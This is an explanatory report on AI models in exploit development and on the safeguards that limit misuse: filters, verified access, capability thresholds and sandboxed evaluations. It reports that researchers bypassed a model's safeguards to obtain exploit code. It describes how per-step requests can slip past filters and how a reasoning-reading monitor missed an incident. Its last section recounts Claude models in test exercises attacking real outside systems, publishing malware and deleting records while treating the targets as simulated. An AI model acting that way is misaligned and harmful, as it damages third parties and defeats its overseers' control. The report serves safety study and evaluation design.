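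An attacker who can run code on one machine often still has more to do. Code execution in V8 still leaves an attacker inside Chrome's outer sandbox. Booz Allen Hamilton lists the stages that usually follow a first breach of a network, including keeping a stable presence, stealing credentials, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. After exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw, attackers raised their privileges, stole data and installed further malware.

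Agents can manage some of these stages too. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. But much of this work depends on passwords, permissions and network settings, and a debugger attached to one program shows little about them.

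## Which safeguards can limit misuse?

Attackers and defenders use the same runtime tools, so a useful safeguard has to hinder attackers without taking the tools away from everyone else. Safeguards can apply to four things: the tools an agent can run, the requests a model will answer, the people who can use the model, and the environment in which evaluators test it.

| Point of control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
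|---|---|---|
| Tools | An agent misusing a tool inside a harness that the provider runs | Anyone who installs the same free tool on their own machine |
| The model's behaviour | Open requests to a hosted model for an exploit | Harmful requests that look harmless, and altered copies of downloadable models |
| Access to the model | Anonymous use of the strongest models with reduced safeguards | Misuse by an approved or hijacked account, and use of other models |
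| The test environment | A model under test reaching real systems | Misuse after the model's release |

### Why restricting debuggers achieves little

A provider can limit debugging only in the harnesses it runs itself. GDB is free software that anyone can download, and an attacker who reaches a model through its API also supplies the harness, so the attacker decides whether the agent gets a debugger. In its own harnesses, a provider might let the debugger attach only to programs in an isolated workspace, which would prevent some accidents but do little to stop a determined attacker.

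A ban would also hurt programmers who use debuggers to find everyday mistakes and maintainers who repair vulnerabilities. Attackers could replace much of what they lost by adding print statements to a program and rebuilding it. Even a perfectly enforced ban might not slow them much, since K-REPRO triggered almost as many kernel flaws without GDB as with it.

Export law treats debuggers as general tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list has covered "intrusion software" since 2013. The term means software designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections such as address randomisation and sandboxes, in order to extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Many exploits fit this definition, but it expressly excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering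 tools. A separate exemption for software in the public domain would probably cover GDB anyway.

The list controls technology for developing intrusion software, and systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver or command it, but not intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that the control on technology could apply to someone who sent details of a flaw to a developer abroad. In 2017 the member countries exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or in response to a cyber incident. A general-purpose language model does not obviously count as "specially designed" to generate exploits, though a harness sold for that purpose might.

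In June 2026 the US government applied export controls directly to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an order on 12 June required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

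The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order cut off the models' legitimate users because of an ability that was already widely available.

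### What filters stop

ExploitGym provides the clearest measurement of how well a filter blocks exploit work. Wang and colleagues ran the main tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers, with the companies' filters off, and GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks. They then retested it with OpenAI's default filters on, which blocked the agent before it made any tool call in 88.2% of cases. In the remaining cases, an average of 4.4 requests got through, but the agent was still surveying the target and made no progress towards an exploit.

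In most cases, the agent never got to run a command, so the tools it had made no difference. Stopping an agent before it runs a command therefore has a large advantage over restricting its tools.

But Wang and colleagues used only the default prompts, which openly ask for an exploit, and did not try to get past the filter as an attacker would. Their test shows that the filter stops users who state their purpose plainly, but it did not measure how much effort it would take to defeat the filter. Many steps in an exploit chain, such as finding out why a program crashed or which object sits next to another, also look like ordinary debugging when a filter checks them one at a time.

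Developers also train models to refuse on their own. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, so trained refusals alone would have stopped little of this work.

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model produces. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very safe to get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique described in the report in over 99% of cases, but also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against attempts to bypass its safeguards.

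False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in 10,000 requests is harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Security researchers probably send a large share of these, since their work most resembles an attack.

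*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, and CyberScoop expected the June changes to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Later versions may have eased the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

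A more basic limit is that a company can filter only the requests that pass through its own servers. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can leave out the filter and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Downloadable models can already build some exploits, as MiMo did in ExploitBench, but MiMo performed well below the best hosted models, so filters on those models still limit what attackers can do. How long that lasts depends on how quickly downloadable models improve.

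### Verified access

Since filters also stop legitimate researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic relax them for users they approve. OpenAI's programme, originally Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for advanced vulnerability research, including checking whether an exploit works, and gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity.

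OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains or bypassing authentication.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the completion rate barely rose. The model's own refusals evidently did nearly all the blocking for these requests, whereas in ExploitGym the filters were decisive for GPT-5.5. With the same Blue access, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did write exploits on ExploitBench, where it outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard 300-turn setting. The model probably responds differently to a contained benchmark than to a request that resembles an attack on a live system.

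OpenAI has since limited reduced refusals in its newer models to Red, the stricter tier. Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses can apply for Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a verified security setup. Even for approved users, reduced refusals are off until someone enables them, and users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

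Anthropic makes a similar division by offering the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations that do security work can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. Some defenders can also use Mythos inside a finished product. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a service for securing software.

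The difference between Fable and Mythos therefore lies in the safeguards around the model. Someone who stole the model's files would get its full abilities whichever name it was sold under.

Verification mainly deters people who don't want to be identified, and it gives the company a customer to investigate if something goes wrong. An approved person can still misuse their access, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An attacker might also hijack an approved account, which is presumably why OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September. An honest user's agent may also go beyond its instructions, so OpenAI encourages customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

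These checks also exclude some people who would use the models responsibly. Independent researchers cannot currently apply for Daybreak Red, even though they find and report many flaws.

### How cyber thresholds treat tools

Companies decide when they need such safeguards partly by testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A "tool-augmented" model can reach Critical by developing working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. In August 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical.

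The Critical definition applies to a model with tools but does not list them. The cyber threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mentions no tools and depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. Neither company treats a debugger as dangerous in itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Providers can voluntarily follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, including through automated exploit generation, but lets them define their own risk levels. The chapter is more specific about testing. It says evaluators should put as much effort into getting results from the model as realistic attackers would, and should give it the tools and supporting software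 it is likely to have in use.

This requirement matters because a weak setup can make a model look safer than it is. If evaluators omit a free debugger that any attacker can install, the model may score below a threshold that it would cross in real use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts, or instructions suited to each model, might have raised the models' scores. In Jang and colleagues' kernel tests, changing the harness nearly doubled one model's score.

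Evaluators also have to switch off the filters to measure the model's ability alone. GPT-5.5 would have scored zero on ExploitGym under OpenAI's default settings. That score would have reasonably estimated what an unsophisticated user could get from the hosted product, but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. The other three are how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon finding would rank low on the first criterion if other models could indeed do the same.

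### When test environments fail

A realistic capability test runs an agent on someone's computers with hacking tools, a goal and no filters. If the agent can escape the test environment, little else prevents it from attacking real systems.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and they wrongly stated that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open.

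| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like that of the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
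| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then realised that it was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as mainly operational failures because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since that model continued in most reruns.

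Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found no attempt to conceal the attacks and no goal beyond solving the exercise. Anthropic built the models it was assessing, but it has also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

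The assessment also found that other safeguards would have worked to varying degrees. The classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents studied in depth, and the automatic review in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake, a weakness that records of network connections and commands would not have.

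In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation can also fail, especially when the model inside is good at exploiting software. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 was the model in the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the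 testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

Finding such incidents afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed the Opus 4.6 case because it did not cover the right set of records. A broader search of about 481 million records found no further incidents of similar severity.

Evaluators can give agents realistic tools on a closed network. Wang and colleagues sent all of ExploitGym's outside traffic through a proxy that allowed only package downloads and the tools needed to build V8. An agent could still install GDB through the proxy. Evaluators could block package downloads too if they installed the debuggers in advance or kept a local, read-only copy of the package repositories. OpenAI now runs its own versions of ExploitGym and ExploitBench in hardened, isolated environments, and it monitors the ExploitGym runs for misaligned behaviour.
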